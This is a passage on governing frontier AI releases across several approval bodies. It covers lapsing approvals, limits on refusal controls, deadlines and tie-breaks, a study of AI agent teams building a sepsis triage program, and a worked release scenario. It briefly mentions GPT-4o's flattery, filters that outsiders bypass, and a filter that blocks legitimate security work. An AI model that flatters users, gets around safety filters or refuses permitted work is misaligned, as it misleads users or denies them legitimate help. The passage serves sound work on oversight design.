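A shared audit would save money, but it would do less for safety than several separate ones, because any mistake in it would mislead every authority that relied on it. The developer also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The authorities could reduce both problems by choosing the auditor jointly and replacing it every few years.

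An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. It can establish whether a company follows its own procedures, which change slowly, but it can't provide assurance about a model the company has retrained since the audit.

### Approvals that lapse and levers with limits

After a material change to the model, a body's approval should lapse until the body renews it. Each body's list of the facts its approval depends on, described earlier, can be used to determine which changes are material, especially if the list gives numbers for those facts.

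The lists also save work. Suppose five bodies oversee a system that its developer updates 20 times a year. If every body renews its approval after every update, that takes 100 reviews a year. If an update affects only one body's list on average, 20 are enough. No list will be complete, so the bodies also need to do a full review from time to time, even if nothing seems to have changed.

Limits on what each team can set keep both from breaking their agreement: the deployment team can't raise access above 5.6, and the safety team can't raise refusals above 0. Both limits are needed. If only access is limited, the safety team will raise refusals to 1.07, and the deployment team's loss will rise to 45.56 with no way for it to respond. The deployment team still does better than in the contest, but it would be unlikely to have agreed to this arrangement.

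A team may get around a limit on one control by using another. For example, a safety team that has promised not to tighten refusals could get much the same effect by adding a cautious standing instruction. The rule should therefore also limit the result, such as the share of harmless requests that the system turns away.

Fixed limits can also be dangerous in an emergency. If somebody discovers a new way to make the model write attack code, the safety team must be able to tighten refusals that night. An exception could allow this for 72 hours, after which the old setting returns unless the other bodies agree to an extension. Without an expiry time, temporary restrictions tend to stay, because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting one just before something goes wrong.

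### Deadlines, ties and overrides

A deadline has little effect unless the rules state what happens if it passes without a decision, and a British pilot shows what can happen without such a rule. The UK regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a voluntary body. From April 2024 they ran a one-year pilot that gave free, informal advice to companies whose products were regulated by at least two of them. One regulator led the drafting of each answer, and every regulator involved had to approve it.

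The target was eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, according to DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). The regulators differed in their sign-off procedures and tolerance for risk, and some were still writing the policy that a company was asking about. Applicants also caused part of the delay, because many weren't sure what to ask. Missing the target seems to have had no consequences except a longer wait for the company.

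The forum received 30 applications, answered 9 in full and helped 11 others in part, at a total cost of about £1.27 million. That is roughly £63,000 for each applicant it helped, though the total includes set-up, marketing and an evaluation. Companies valued the advice, and one said it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing which rules applied. The regulators got faster at combining their views once they began to share early drafts instead of finished positions.

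This process produced only non-binding advice. Four regulators would presumably take longer to reach a joint decision that a company could challenge in court. After the pilot, the forum shifted towards helping many companies at once. DRCF (2026) describes a successor to the pilot that began in October 2025 and focuses only on AI agents that carry out tasks for their users.

Any deadline needs a rule for what happens when a body misses it. If silence counts as consent, an understaffed regulator loses its chance to object, and a developer can exploit this by submitting several models at once during the August holidays. Counting silence as refusal lets any body block a release by doing nothing. A fairer rule would start the review period only when the file is complete and send late cases to a tie-breaker, who need not treat silence as either consent or refusal.

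A tie-break can cause deadlocks as well as end them, because a side that expects to win it has no reason to compromise. One remedy comes from salary disputes in American baseball, where the arbitrator must choose either the player's figure or the club's. Each side has a reason to be moderate, since the more extreme figure will probably lose. The same rule could work for competing release plans. It fails when both plans are bad, so the tie-breaker should be able to reject any plan that breaks a fixed limit.

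An override should take effect only when the executives give written reasons for it. Otherwise the next reviewer can't tell whether they had better evidence or just wanted to meet a launch date. The executives should address the specific evidence behind the decision they are reversing and state what finding would change their minds. They can still give empty reasons and go ahead, but a board or court will have a record to compare with what happened later.

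### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can organise AI agents in many different ways and compare how well each works on the same task, whereas no company will put the same release through thirty differently organised committees. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising agents that were building a program together.

In one task, the program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose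 between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues scored safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

Sometimes a single agent did the whole job. In the ordinary team, a manager agent divided it among eight coder agents, all running on the same language model. The ordinary team's safety score was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and at most about 5 points lower with two other models. The gaps were smaller on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

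The table gives the gain in safety score over the ordinary team, in percentage points averaged across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

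Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a separate reviewer, having coders review one another, and having a manager review everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these setups consistently closed the gap, and neither did making every coder responsible for overall safety or telling coders to pass their concerns to the manager. The safety lead was different because it had to make sure the finished program was safe and could change any file to do so.

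Transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why. Agents in the ordinary team were less likely to try out the finished program, notice that it missed patients and attempt a repair. In the statistical analysis, these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap between a single agent and a team. The researchers observed the behaviours but didn't assign them, so the analysis doesn't prove that they caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap, which could be chance. A safety lead without a written specification made almost no difference in that task.

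This is indirect evidence about institutions at best. The agents shared one goal, whereas approval bodies are hard to coordinate because their goals differ. No agent had a budget, a career or a legal duty. Each team's agents ran on copies of one model, so a reviewer was likely to share the coder's blind spots. Human reviewers from different professions might do better. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, with support from an Anthropic programme. A high safety score isn't always a good result, because a program that treats every patient catches every case, and 31% of the sepsis runs had a perfect score.

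Still, the sepsis result resembles what happened with GPT-4o's flattery, where each change passed its own check but the combination behaved in a way nobody wanted. This is a reason to make one person responsible for testing the finished system, even if several bodies then decide on it. That person needs the authority to have faults repaired, but doesn't need a say in anyone else's approval.

### One release from first evidence to first change

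Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model that is good at writing software. The safety group, the deployment team, the company's privacy office, a hosting partner and a national regulator all have an interest in the release, and they have agreed on the schedule below. The regulator keeps its legal powers whatever it signs, so its agreement is only a promise.

| Day | What happens | If nobody acts |
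|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer opens the evidence file and freezes the version under review | No review starts |
| 1–7 | Each body lists the facts its approval will depend on and the tests it wants | The chief operating officer completes the list |
| 8–35 | The developer runs the tests, an outside assessor repeats some of them, and one engineer tries out the whole system | The model stays inside the company |
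| 36–45 | The safety group checks the fixed limits, and the other bodies review the same version in parallel | The case goes to the tie-breaker |
| 46–50 | The chief operating officer breaks any tie, with written reasons | The model stays inside the company |
| 51–57 | Any body can appeal to a committee of the board | The decision stands |
| 58 | Release begins | The model stays inside the company |

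One limit, fixed in advance, is that the model may produce working attack code in no more than 2% of attempts on a standard test. In the first run it does so in 240 of 4,000 attempts, or 6%. Nobody can trade this limit for something else, so the developer adds a safety filter and records the filtered system in the file as a new version. The rate drops to 48 in 4,000, or 1.2%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 0.9% and 1.6%, so the system passes. With the same rate in only 1,000 attempts, the range would have extended above 2%.

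The filter also blocks 8% of legitimate security work. The deployment team wants to give the model to every subscriber at once, but the safety group wants to restrict it to vetted firms for three months because outsiders nearly always find ways around a new filter. Both accept the test results, so more testing wouldn't settle the disagreement.

The tie-breaker must choose one of the two plans. The deployment team knows this, so it moderates its plan and proposes to start with 5% of subscribers for two weeks. The safety group keeps to three months. The chief operating officer picks the deployment team's plan and writes that few people could misuse the model in those two weeks, and that a bypass that pushes the rate back above 2% would change the decision.

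The safety group appeals because the written reasons omit a fact in the file, that the hosting partner needs ten days to install a new filter. If somebody found a bypass at the end of the first week, the model would reach all subscribers before a new filter was in place. The committee overrides the decision on that point alone and extends the first stage to four weeks. Release begins on day 58.

On day 120, the developer retrains the model to answer medical questions better. It repeats the listed tests and measures an attack-code rate of 108 in 4,000, or 2.7%. The safety group, the hosting partner and the regulator had all listed that rate, so their approvals don't extend to the new version. The privacy office's approval still holds because the company hasn't changed how it handles user data. Meanwhile, subscribers keep the old version, which is the default for an update that adds features.

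The developer adjusts the filter, which brings the rate down to 1.3%. The three bodies need to read only the part of the file that changed, and they renew their approvals within five days. If the update had instead repaired a dangerous flaw, the default would have been reversed, and the safety group alone could have released it for 14 days while the others finished their reviews.

None of the bodies listed how confidently the model answers a medical question when it doesn't know the answer, so no approval would lapse if the retraining made the model more overconfident in those cases. The engineer who tries out the whole system might notice, or reviewers might find the problem at the next full review. But full reviews happen every six months, so patients could get bad advice for half a year.
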